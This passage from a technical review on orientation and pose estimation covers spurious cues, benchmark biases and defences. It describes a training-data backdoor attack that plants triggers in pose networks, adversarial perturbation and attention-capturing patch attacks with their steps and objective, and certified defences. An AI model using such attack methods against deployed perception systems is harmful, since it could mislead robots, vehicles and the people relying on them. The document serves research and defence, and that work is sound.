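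Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a model ignore the instruction. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task. The square identified the task perfectly, so the model could have learned to rely on it alone. But when the square and the instruction conflicted, the model still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task shown by the square in only 7 to 8% of episodes.

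They attribute this to the model's existing ability to use instructions before fine-tuning, which meant it could fit the training data without learning the square. When either of two cues is enough, training seems to favour the one the model can already use. Checking which features match the labels is therefore a risky way to predict which shortcuts a model will learn. But the result comes from one fairly short fine-tuning run of about 15,000 steps, and a longer run or a model with no prior training might learn the square.

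### Eyes against head

In these experiments, the model receives text as words and the image as patches that pass through a separate encoder. Two parts of an object pass through the same encoder and may share patches, and the model has to tell them apart before it can weight them differently. How a model weights text against an image therefore doesn't show how it would weight a rod against a peg.

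Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, came closer by putting head and eye direction in conflict. They took 1,360 photos of a man at a table with two to four objects and asked models which object he was looking at. In some photos he turned his head towards the object. In others he kept his head still and moved only his eyes from one object to the next, which resembles a displacement test.

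GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object the head pointed at more often than the one the eyes pointed at. Their choices also didn't shift with the eyes, so the eyes had almost no weight. GPT-4o and InternLM-XComposer2 relied mainly on the head but responded slightly to the eyes. When the man turned his head naturally and there were four objects, GPT-5.2 was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People scored 76% on a similar set of photos.

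Zhang and colleagues' results don't separate poor weighting of the eyes from poor perception. A low weight might be reasonable because the eyes are small. Zhang and colleagues point out that the photos contained enough information, since people solved most of them at the same low resolution and higher resolution didn't help GPT-5.2. But an ideal observer weights a cue by how accurately it can read that cue, so a model that can't read eyes at all should ignore them. The study didn't measure how well the models read the eyes alone or make the eyes less clear in steps. The models also made many errors when the head and eyes agreed, which suggests that poor perception is at least part of the problem.

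Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn to rely on the head from their training data, since people in most photos face what they are looking at and head direction is enough to judge their gaze. They fine-tuned GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model, on their own photos. Its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 34.2% when the head and eyes disagreed, and from 62.8% to 70.0% when they agreed. The larger gain on conflicting photos fits this explanation. However, they split the photos into training and test sets at random, so the same people and similar scenes appeared in both. Some of the gain may not carry over to new people or scenes.

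A conflict between head and body would be closer to the question of which way a whole person faces, but no published test of it has turned up. Researchers usually specify in the prompt which part defines the direction. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), a method for answering spatial questions from another viewpoint, defines a person's direction by the head in its prompt and instructs the model to ignore the torso. An example in DORI's prompts instead uses the direction of the body. A model that follows instructions could be right under both definitions by weighting head and body in opposite ways, so a test has to state which direction counts as correct or deliberately leave the choice open.

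The log-odds method would suit such a test well, because it can detect a change in preference too small to change the chosen answer. An experimenter could photograph people with their heads turned to one side, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the head's direction and the body's. Covering one part would show how the model reads the other alone, and blurring each separately would show whether the preference depends on each part's reliability. Adding a third cue, such as the direction of the feet, would let the experimenter test whether a model discounts a part because it disagrees with the other two.

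## Spurious cues and planted triggers

A cue can be reliable throughout training and still ruin an estimate in use. Suppose every training photograph shows a toy car in the same position on the same patterned mat. A network can judge the car's heading from its body or from the mat, and the mat may be easier to read. The mat is a spurious cue, meaning one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it. If someone puts the car down at a different angle on the mat, the mat will no longer predict the car's heading.

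### A background with a weight of 0.8

Say that one part of an object indicates its heading with an error variance of 1 (in square degrees), and the background does so with an error variance of 0.25. If the errors are independent, inverse-variance weighting gives the background

$$w=\frac{1/0.25}{1/1+1/0.25}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8$$

A weight of 0.8 on the background is right for the training images. It reduces the error variance to 0.2, compared with 1 for the part alone, so training that minimises squared error pushes a network towards it. If the background cue is then off by 30 degrees, the estimate moves by $0.8\times30=24$ degrees, even though the part is as accurate as before, because the part has only a fifth of the weight.

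A few counterexamples in training would have prevented most of this. If the background cue is shifted by 30 degrees in a share $p$ of the training images, half of them in each direction, its error variance becomes $0.25+900p$.

| Training images with a misleading background | Best weight for the background | Shift when it misleads by 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 24 degrees |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.47 | 14 degrees |
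| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 2.9 degrees |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.3 degrees |

The weight of 0.8 also gives a higher mean squared error than using the part alone, unless the background misleads in fewer than one in 720 of the images the model sees in use.

The background can be a useful cue to orientation. *Viewpoint Estimation* (2018) suggests that the direction of the waves could help show which way a boat faces, and that passengers on a platform could do the same for a train. *Context-based Object Viewpoint Estimation* (2017) describes earlier work that improved pose estimates by taking neighbouring objects into account. These links should hold outside the training set, while the one between the car and the mat won't. The training images alone aren't enough to determine which links will hold.

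### When a robust estimator would catch it

A spurious cue is consistent with the other evidence in each image throughout training. It becomes an outlier only when that correlation breaks and the cue conflicts with most of the other evidence in the same image. Whether a robust estimator then rejects the cue depends on how much sound evidence there is and how the estimator counts it.

Suppose several parts indicate 0 degrees, each with an error variance of 1, and the background indicates 30 degrees. The last column below multiplies each cue's weight from training by a redescending penalty that levels off at 10 degrees.

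| Number of parts | Background's share of the weight | Weighted average | Redescending estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 24 degrees | 30 degrees |
| 3 | 0.57 | 17.1 degrees | 30 degrees |
| 5 | 0.44 | 13.3 degrees | 0 degrees |
| 9 | 0.31 | 9.2 degrees | 0 degrees |

The robust rule makes the error worse with one or three parts. The background holds more than half the weight, so the rule discards the object as the outlier. Hou and colleagues' robust attention layer has the same weakness because it starts from the learned attention weights.

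An estimator could instead divide each residual by that cue's own standard deviation and cap every cue's penalty at the same level. The background would then count as a single vote, so two agreeing parts would be enough to reject it, but one part would only tie with it.

Both rules require the background to be a separate piece of evidence. But in a network, the features of each patch usually also depend on its surroundings. If the mat shifts the heading indicated by every patch of the car by the same 24 degrees, the error does not show up in any residual.

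### Markers around the object

Govi, Sapienza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, found that pose estimation on LINEMOD, a standard benchmark, depends strongly on the background. LINEMOD's photographs show each object on a board edged with printed black-and-white markers. The dataset's creators used the markers to work out the board's pose and, because the object had a fixed place on the board, the object's pose too. The markers therefore predict the pose labels almost perfectly, and they are visible in both the training and test images.

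Govi and colleagues tested EfficientPose, a direct regressor that takes the whole image as input, on three LINEMOD objects. They trained one version on the original images and another on images in which a black square covered the markers, then tested each version on both kinds of image. The table gives ADD accuracy for the ape and the can, and ADD-S accuracy for the glue, which is symmetric.

| Object | Trained with markers, tested with markers | Trained with markers, tested with them covered | Trained with markers covered, tested with them covered | Trained with markers covered, tested with them visible |
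|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 87.7% | 1.6% | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Can | 98.5% | 3.2% | 99.2% | 16.7% |
| Glue | 100% | 30.3% | 100% | 40.8% |

The objects looked the same in every test, but a large black square is an unusual input, and in some images the network no longer detected the ape at all. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the network relied on the markers to judge orientation. Turning the board under the object and checking whether the predicted pose turns with the board would measure that more directly.

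Training with covered markers didn't remove the dependence. Govi and colleagues used the true pose to place each black square, so the square's edges revealed the pose just as the markers had. They think the network trained on the glue relied on those edges. The experiment covers only one network and three objects, but it suggests that when a network receives the whole image, a high LINEMOD score may come partly from cues on the board.

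Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, found another kind of dependence on the background. They trained a linear model to read the angle of a round picture, such as one of a dog, pasted onto a background, using the outputs of the image encoders from two multimodal models, LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6. When the background of lines or squares stayed still, the mean error was between 0.6 and 2.2 degrees. When they rotated the background as well, the error rose to between 78 and 97 degrees, about the same as the 90 degrees expected from guessing.

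The background was the same in every training image, so the formula couldn't have learned to use it as a cue to the angle. It failed on different backgrounds because nothing in training had required it to handle them. For LLaVA 1.5, the formula was fitted to only 288 training images with about 590,000 numbers per image, so many other formulas would have fitted equally well. The result shows a weakness in this formula, but it doesn't prove that the models themselves depend on the background in the same way.

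### Typical views and upright photographs

Photographs show many objects much more often from some sides than from others. In *HOT3D* (2024), a dataset of people handling objects, bowls are usually upright and a birdhouse usually faces the camera. *HOT3D* suggests that these tendencies may be useful as prior information. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a large collection of everyday objects with pose labels, has a slight bias towards frontal views from a little above.

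The typical view of an object in the training images acts like one more cue. Suppose birdhouses in those images face the camera on average, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and a single picture indicates the direction with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The best estimate then gives the picture a weight of 0.8 and the typical view 0.2. For birdhouses like those in training, this reduces the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 8.9 degrees. But a birdhouse turned by 90 degrees is estimated at 72, and if blur raises the picture's standard deviation to 20, the estimate falls to 45. Rejecting outlying parts of the image can't remove this bias, because the bias comes from the network's parameters.

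*BAT3R* (2026), a method for reconstructing jointed 3D shapes from photographs, fails more often on front and rear views than on side views. This may be partly because the training data has too few front and rear views, but a front view also hides more of a long object, so it would probably be harder even with balanced data.

Photographs also have a typical rotation in the image plane. They are rarely tilted sideways, as *Floating No More* (2024) points out, and standard methods for estimating the camera's viewpoint struggle when it looks steeply up or down. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested how well multimodal models recognise that a photograph isn't upright. They rotated each picture counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked which rotation it was. These are the scores on a set of 50 photographs:

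| | 0 degrees | 90 degrees | 180 degrees | 270 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

A model could score 100% on upright pictures by always answering "upright". Qwen's 3% on upside-down pictures suggests that its high score on upright ones comes largely from answering "upright" by default. GPT-5 can usually tell upright from upside down, but not one sideways rotation from the other. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

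When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only which way a picture had been turned by 90 degrees, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and 259 of 300 turned clockwise. This bias makes a simple vote effective. The researchers showed the model four copies of a picture, each turned 90 degrees further than the last, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the most common result. GPT-4o then scored between 80% and 88% at every rotation.

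The four copies always include an upright one and an upside-down one, which GPT-4o usually identifies correctly. If it answers 90 degrees for both sideways copies, one of those answers is right, so three of the four votes agree. The method wouldn't help much if the model always mistook each sideways rotation for the other, because the votes would split evenly. The method also needs four times as many calls and a known list of possible rotations.

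### One telltale part

Relying on headlights or a face is a different problem, because these parts do show which side is the front. Many definitions of the task require it. Tasnim and colleagues, for example, told their human experts to define a vehicle's front by its headlights or grille, and an animal's by its face or head. For chairs, *Allocentric Perceiver* uses the direction in which a person would sit, which is harder to reduce to a single part. But when a model relies on one part to tell front from back, misreading that part can reverse its answer.

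*Orientation Matters* (2025) gives some indirect evidence. It used Gemini 2.0 to pick out the front views of 3D objects, and the model's mistakes were then corrected by hand. The prompt suggested finding the most obvious feature, working out which way it pointed, and inferring the object's orientation from that. The model failed on objects without clear front features, where telling front from back often requires reasoning from the side view.

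Such mistakes can also enter training data. To label training data for the first Orient Anything, Wang and colleagues asked a multimodal model to choose an object's front from four views. If the labelling model relies on a misleading feature, a network trained on its labels can learn to do the same.

These examples don't measure how much weight the telltale part receives. To measure it, an experimenter could swap the headlights and tail lights in photographs of cars and count how often the model's prediction reverses. The photographs of a man whose head and eyes pointed at different objects used the same idea.

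### Spurious cues in recognition

Researchers had already found that recognition networks depend on backgrounds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite Waterbirds, a 2019 dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water. A network trained on it may classify a land bird as a waterbird just because there is water behind it. In medicine, networks trained to detect pneumonia may rely on metal tokens in the images instead of signs of disease.

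By 2022, the strongest networks seemed to depend less on the background. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* reports that replacing the background with plain grey lowered the accuracy of most networks on unusual poses but raised it for the best ones. Rotating only the background behind an upright object hurt some of the weaker networks but didn't affect the best ones.

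Multimodal models still use such cues. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and object detectors to find spurious cues automatically. Removing the cues made models worse at recognising objects that were present. When an object was absent, models were more than ten times as likely to report seeing it if the cues were present.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from GPT-4o's mistakes on existing questions about images. They started with 11,225 errors, and GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected those that seemed to come from a spurious cue. For each remaining question, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models lost 30 points or more when the cue was present. This left 124 cues, each with one original image and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 questions.

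The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the original questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for guessing, while scores on ordinary questions from the same sources ranged from 64 to 85%. The benchmark consists of questions GPT-4o had got wrong, which partly explains the low scores, especially GPT-4o's. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test, and on those o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. But only two of the 124 cues concerned spatial relationships, so the benchmark provides little evidence about orientation.

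When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe any spurious features before answering, its score on the generated images rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, but its score on ordinary questions fell by about two points.

### A correlation planted on purpose

Most spurious cues get into training data by accident, but an attacker can also plant one. In the 6DAttack experiments, published in December 2025, Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker can alter some of the training data but can't control the training. The attacker adds an extra object, called a trigger, to some images and shifts their pose labels by a fixed amount. The trained network should then work normally until the trigger appears in a scene.

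The tests covered PVNet on LINEMOD and YCB-Video objects; DenseFusion, which regresses the pose from colour and depth, on YCB-Video objects; and PoseDiffusion on the apples in the CO3D dataset. The triggers, which included a banana and a Rubik's cube, appeared in 5 to 20% of the training images. The table gives ADD accuracy. In the last column, a prediction is correct if it matches the attacker's chosen pose.

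| System and object | Normal scenes, no attack | Normal scenes, after the attack | Scenes with the trigger, attacker's pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box | 100% | 97.6–100% | 56.2–97.7% |
| DenseFusion, pitcher | 99.9% | 97.2–100% | 66.2–95.4% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple | 71.8% | 71.3–72.5% | 70.8–72.8% |
| PVNet, can | 54.4% | 18.0–54.0% | 8.4–18.0% |
| PVNet, cracker box | 53.9% | 42.1–53.3% | 29.8–37.5% |

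Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 100% for every attacked network and 0% for networks trained without triggers. They count an attack as successful if the predicted pose was wrong by four different measures, even if it was not the pose the attacker wanted. The attacker's control over the pose varied a lot. PoseDiffusion produced the attacker's pose about as often as it normally produced the true one, while PVNet produced the attacker's pose for the can in at most 18% of scenes.

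Routine testing would probably reveal the attack in one case, where PVNet's accuracy on normal scenes with the can fell from 54.4% to 18.0%. For the cat, accuracy on normal scenes rose from 38.1% to 56.5% after an attack, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

A simplified model shows why an attack can leave normal scenes unaffected. Write the estimate as

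$$\hat\theta=\hat\theta_{\text{parts}}+b\,t$$

where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The altered labels teach the network the shift $b$. In normal scenes $t$ is 0, so $b$ has no effect, and no test on normal scenes can detect it. A weighted average can move the answer only as far as the cue's own reading, but $b$ can in principle have any size, however small the trigger. Robust voting doesn't help when all the keypoints move together.

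The same model suggests why the defence that Guo and colleagues tried didn't work. They fine-tuned a network trained with 5% altered images on various amounts of clean data. Predictions in scenes with the trigger moved away from the attacker's exact pose, but they were still wrong, and the attack's success rate didn't change. On clean images the error doesn't depend on $b$, so fine-tuning on them does nothing to reduce $b$. In a real network, the parameters that play the role of $b$ also affect normal predictions, which could explain why the predictions in scenes with the trigger moved at all. Training on scenes that contain the trigger and have correct labels should be more effective, but the defender would first have to know what the trigger is.

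### Varying the training data and labelling parts

Generating varied training images can break many accidental links between cues and answers at once. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images in which a spurious cue pointed to the wrong answer. Its accuracy on original questions with cues it hadn't been trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test set contained only about 25 of these questions. Its overall performance fell by 14%.

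Rendering 3D models can show objects from every side, but existing collections of 3D models are biased. Wang and colleagues note that these collections overrepresent buildings and characters, and that many of the models come in a fixed pose, unlike real objects.

When Gopinath and colleagues rotated both the pasted picture and the background in the training images, the error on images with both rotated fell from 78–97 degrees to 1.3–3.9 degrees, even with line patterns that weren't in the training set. But they don't specify whether the two rotated independently. If both always turned by the same angle, the background was a perfect cue, and the formula might not have learned to ignore it.

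*A Pose Proposal and Refinement Network for Better Object Pose Estimation* (2020) replaced LINEMOD backgrounds with random photographs during training, but it also varied the colours, positions and rotations, so its overall accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the backgrounds. Random backgrounds also remove useful context, such as the waves around a boat. An edit that follows the object's pose can become a new cue, as the black squares showed.

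Another approach is to add missing or difficult views. *Targeted Hard Sample Synthesis Based on Estimated Pose and Occlusion Error* (2024) renders more images from angles where the network makes large errors or has few examples, and BAT3R adds views chosen to complement the existing ones. Niu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on rotated photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures from 5% to about 80%. Its accuracy on the two sideways rotations kept fluctuating, with gains on one matched by losses on the other.

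Balanced data can also make a network slightly worse on typical images. In the birdhouse example, removing the bias toward the typical view corrects the 18-degree error on a birdhouse turned sideways, but raises the standard deviation of the error on ordinary ones from 8.9 to 10 degrees.

Labelling parts can direct training towards the right evidence. For example, fine-tuning on photographs that included some with the head and eyes pointing in different directions more than doubled the accuracy of the gaze model GazeLLE on such cases. But part labels specify only what the network should output, and it may still use other evidence. PVNet learns from the correct positions of keypoints on the object, yet the attack still trained it to shift its predicted keypoints when an unrelated object was in view.

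## Adversarial perturbations, spread out or confined to one region

An attacker who has no access to the training data can still alter the image with an adversarial perturbation, a change chosen to cause an error. The perturbation can be a faint change to every pixel, or a patch, which is a small region whose pixels the attacker sets freely. A faint change makes every part of the object slightly wrong, so rejecting outliers doesn't help. A patch makes a few parts arbitrarily wrong and leaves the others alone, which is the problem robust estimators are designed to handle.

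### A faint change to every pixel

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues published U6DA, which they believe was the first adversarial attack on 6D pose networks. An attacker would normally calculate how each pixel affects the final pose, but in a two-stage system RANSAC blocks that calculation. U6DA therefore attacks a different network. Every pose estimator has to find the object in the image, so Zhang and colleagues expected that changes which mislead a segmentation network would also mislead pose networks. They trained a segmentation network on LINEMOD and used it as follows:

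1. Compute an attention map, which marks the areas of the image that most affect how the network segments the object. (The map comes from gradients and is unrelated to attention in transformers.)
2. Shift this map by 110 to 160 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The images measure 640 by 480 pixels.
3. Adjust the pixels so that the altered image's map moves towards the shifted one. Do this five times, without changing any colour value by more than 16 on the scale of 0 to 255.
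4. Give the altered image to the pose networks.

The table shows ADD accuracy averaged over 13 LINEMOD objects.

| Network | How it computes the pose | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDR-Net | A second network | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| CDPN | Surface coordinates, then RANSAC and PnP | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| PVNet | Votes for keypoints, then PnP | 85.3% | 18.6% |

The attack cut PVNet's accuracy on one object, a bench vise, from 99.52% to 19.65%. GDR-Net, which has no step for rejecting matches, did worst. PVNet did best, even though Zhang and colleagues had tuned the attack's settings on it. PVNet's voting may therefore have protected it somewhat, but the networks also differ in other ways, and an accuracy of 18.6% is still a failure.

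Small changes can have a large effect if they all push the answer in the same direction. Suppose a network's answer were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and changing any one value by one level moved the answer by 0.001 degrees. Changing every value by one level in the harmful direction would move the answer by 10 degrees. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.1 degrees. Real networks aren't simple sums, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that similar behaviour explains GDR-Net's collapse.

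The choice of direction also matters in practice. Two older attacks on the same segmentation network reduced PVNet's accuracy on the bench vise only to 91.2% and 51.9%. With other segmentation networks, accuracy was between 16.3% and 46.1%, so the success of an attacker who doesn't know the pose network depends partly on which segmentation network they happen to choose.

### Errors that agree with one another

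RANSAC fails when bad matches are consistent with the same false pose, as in the example with 100 matches. Shifting matches together by 10 pixels can be enough to make a pose fail the ADD accuracy threshold. U6DA is designed to shift the attention map by more than 100 pixels.

Pictures of PVNet's intermediate output for two objects fit this explanation. After the attack, both the segmentation mask and the field of arrows had moved and changed shape slightly, as they would if the arrows converged on the wrong keypoints. GDR-Net's mask of the visible object became messy instead, which suggests that its errors were less orderly.

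Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many pixels supported the winning keypoints, which would be a more direct test. Strong support for a wrong keypoint would indicate coordinated errors, and weak support would indicate scattered ones. Some pose estimates may also have failed simply because the system lost the object, since the masks became much less accurate as the perturbation grew.

### Compression, training images and depth

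Zhang and colleagues tried two standard defences that process the image before the network receives it. Pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours, raised PVNet's accuracy on the attacked bench vise only from 19.65% to 20.25%. JPEG compression lowered it to 1.74%. They didn't report how compression affects accuracy on unaltered images, so the drop may have occurred because compression removed detail that PVNet needs. The attacker didn't try to get around either defence, so even a good result would have been weak evidence that the defence works.

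More realistic training images didn't improve overall accuracy under attack either. On Linemod-Occlusion, training GDR-Net with physically based renderings raised its accuracy on original images from 47.4% to 56.2%, but its accuracy on attacked images fell from 9.6% to 5.4%. The effect varied by object, and accuracy for the egg box under attack rose from 3.9% to 14.9%.

Networks that also receive depth did much better. Under attack, the average accuracy of DenseFusion fell from 95.3% to 94.8%, that of PVN3D from 99.3% to 93.1%, and that of FFB6D from 99.8% to 89.5%. Depth may have helped by giving the networks a second source of evidence that the attacker had left intact. But PVN3D's accuracy on the driller dropped from 99.3% to 49.9%, so an accurate depth reading doesn't always make a network ignore misleading colours. The test didn't include an attacker who can also alter the depth.

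The usual defence against faint perturbations is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, describe it as generally the most effective defence against attackers who know about it. They add that it generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks and that recognition networks trained this way are still much less accurate under attack. Adversarial training makes each part's evidence harder to change rather than rejecting outliers, so it suits perturbations that cover the whole image.

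### Newer pose systems

The three networks that U6DA defeated date from 2019 to 2021. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on FoundationPose or the other recent leaders of the BOP Challenge. The backdoor attack by Guo and colleagues is newer, but it requires access to the training data. Render-and-compare systems might detect a shifted pose, but they use neural networks to compare the images, and an attacker could target those too.

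The closest recent test, in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), uses image changes that could happen by accident. The system tested helps an aircraft land. A YOLOv8-Pose network finds the four corners of the runway, and PnP computes the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe rolled the camera image by up to 30 degrees, in some tests changed its contrast too, and searched for the combination that caused the largest error. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as unsafe.

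A standard gradient attack found smaller errors than random sampling did. Gradient search can get stuck at the nearest peak of the error curve, while a few dozen random angles cover the whole range. Theau and Ducoffe attribute the result to the shape of that curve rather than to the differentiable PnP solver that the attack requires. Across 1,000 images, that solver's median error was 238 metres, close to the ordinary solver's 201. But it also made some very large errors, so it may have contributed to the attack's failure. Either way, a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a system is robust.

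Their alternative divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes and tests the most promising ones. It keeps every box that could still contain the worst case, given some limit on how fast the error can change. It ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten rounds. In the long run it is guaranteed to find the worst case, under three conditions:

- The network must keep selecting the same detected runway.
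- The predicted corners must move at a limited rate as the image changes.
- The points must not form an arrangement for which PnP becomes unstable.

The last condition may be hard to meet. Theau and Ducoffe give points in a single plane as an example of an unstable arrangement, and the corners of a runway lie in nearly the same plane. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many tests. After a finite number, the method returns the worst error found so far, and a larger one may exist.

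### How a patch captures attention

As the example with ten patches showed, a corrupted patch can gain influence in a transformer through a large attention weight or a large value. A vision transformer that divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel squares has 196 image tokens, and usually one extra token whose output is used for the prediction. If all 197 tokens have the same score, each gets 0.5% of the attention. If one token's score is 9.9 higher than the rest, that token gets 99%.

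Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how one token can draw attention from nearly every query at once. In trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If a patch moves its key towards the query cluster, that key becomes the best match for most queries. Training makes this easier by amplifying small differences between tokens. In the first layer of one model, the product of the query and key matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 175 afterwards.

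Standard attacks make little use of this weakness. They follow the gradient, and the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that rewards capturing attention directly:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{\text{patch}}}{\sqrt d}$$

This is the average score of the patch's key across the queries, before the softmax. The attack combines the scores from different layers with a smooth version of the maximum, so it can concentrate where attention is easiest to capture. Another version uses only the query of the token that produces the answer.

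They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing a 16-by-16 square in the top left corner, using full knowledge of each model. The table shows the share of photographs that the models still classified correctly. The last column shows results for the version of the attack aimed at the answer token.

| Model | Share of image covered | No attack | Standard attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
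| ResNet-50 (no attention) | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, higher resolution | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, higher resolution | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The standard attack was already highly effective against ViT-B. Adding the attention term strengthened the attack most against the high-resolution ViT-B and only a little against DeiT-B. The patch's corner position may also have favoured ResNet-50, because a central patch might do more harm to a convolutional network.

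The results for object detection are more relevant to pose, since many pose systems start with a detector. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image. On 100 photographs, the average precision of one version fell from 54.4 to 2.1. The researchers ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the drop came from the patch hiding objects elsewhere in the image. For this version, an attack aimed only at the first layer's attention was just as effective.

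None of these tests had a model predict orientation. Orient Anything V2 also makes its prediction from one extra token, so a patch that captured that token's attention might be able to set the predicted direction. I found no published test of an optimised patch on a 6D pose network or an orientation model.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that a single patch design disrupted five models that control robots from images in simulation, and that printed patches disrupted a real robot. Moving the patch to another object, without changing its pattern, redirected the disruption to that object. This resembles a displacement test, but it measured disruption of the robot's tasks, not the model's estimate of the object's orientation. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) notes that flat patches work less well when the viewpoint changes, as it often does for a camera on a robot's wrist, and explores adversarial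 3D objects as an alternative.

### Large values in convolutional networks

A patch can dominate the result even in a model without attention. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined ResNet-50, which classifies an image by averaging evidence from many positions. On a set of photographs in ten classes, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of positions favouring a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%. The model misclassified 99.1% of the photographs.

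Xiang and colleagues identify two reasons a small patch can cause a wrong classification. The evidence at each position of ResNet-50 depends on a window of up to 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch falls inside most windows. The patch also creates extremely large values for the wrong class, and those values dominate the average even when many positions favour the right class. A defence therefore has to limit how many positions a patch can affect and how much each position can contribute to the average.

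### Nine votes out of 49

Suppose a network divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid and casts one vote per cell for an object's angle. Each vote depends only on a 64-by-64-pixel window. A square patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the image, can affect at most a 3-by-3 block of votes, so at least 40 of the 49 votes stay the same.

If votes can take any value, the patch can move their mean by any amount. If the network limits every vote to between −90 and 90 degrees, the mean can move by at most

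$$\frac{9\times180}{49}=33.1\text{ degrees}$$

This happens when the patch moves nine votes from one end of the range to the other. If those votes started near 0, the patch can move the mean by only 16.5 degrees.

The median is the 25th of the 49 votes, sorted from lowest to highest. If all nine false votes are too high, it is the 25th of the 40 clean votes, and if all nine are too low, it is the 16th. Whatever the patch looks like, the median lies between those two clean votes. If the clean votes have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, one of the two is typically about 1.7 degrees below the true angle and the other about 1.7 degrees above it.

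These bounds depend on the size of the windows.

| Width of each vote's window | Votes the patch can reach | Largest move of the limited mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 9 | 33 degrees | Between the 16th and 25th clean votes |
| 128 pixels | 25 | 92 degrees | Anywhere from −90 to 90 degrees |
| 483 pixels | 49 | 180 degrees | Anywhere from −90 to 90 degrees |

With 128-pixel windows, the patch controls 25 of the 49 votes, a majority, so the median no longer protects against it. In an ordinary transformer, each token can draw on the whole image after one attention layer, so a single adversarial patch can affect every vote, and taking the median of the tokens would not guarantee any protection.

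The bounds also assume a single patch. An attacker could use three separate squares, each 18 pixels wide, which together cover slightly less area than the original patch. Each could corrupt nine votes, for a total of 27, which would outnumber the 22 clean votes.

### Masking and certified accuracy

*PatchGuard* applies these ideas to classification. It uses a convolutional network with small windows, detects and masks positions with suspiciously strong evidence, and then combines the rest. An earlier defence, the clipped BagNet, also uses small windows but limits the values instead of masking positions, much like the 90-degree limit on each vote.

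Knowing the masking rule helps an attacker only a little. Suppose 40 of 49 votes are clean and all at 0 degrees, and the system removes any vote more than 20 degrees from the median before taking the mean. Nine false votes at 90 degrees would be removed and have no effect. An attacker who knows the rule can place them at 20 degrees, where the system keeps them, but they then move the mean by only $9\times20/49=3.7$ degrees.

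A different way of masking can check a single image. The system removes each 3 by 3 block of votes in turn, which gives 25 masks, and takes the mean of the remaining 40 votes each time. At least one mask removes all the false votes, so if all 25 means agree to within 5 degrees, any of them is within 5 degrees of the mean that excludes the patch's votes. If they disagree, the system can refuse to answer. The attacker could still force a refusal, which would be a problem for a moving car. Xiang and colleagues therefore aim to recover the right answer, which is harder than detecting the attack.

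Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and a proof shows that no permitted patch can change it. The proof covers attackers who know everything about the defence. Xiang and colleagues point out that two earlier defences, which tried to spot or smooth out patches but had no such proof, weren't robust against strong attackers who adapted to them. *PatchGuard* reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods with proofs. Its proof covers one patch anywhere in the image, including on top of the object, but the defender must know the patch's maximum size.

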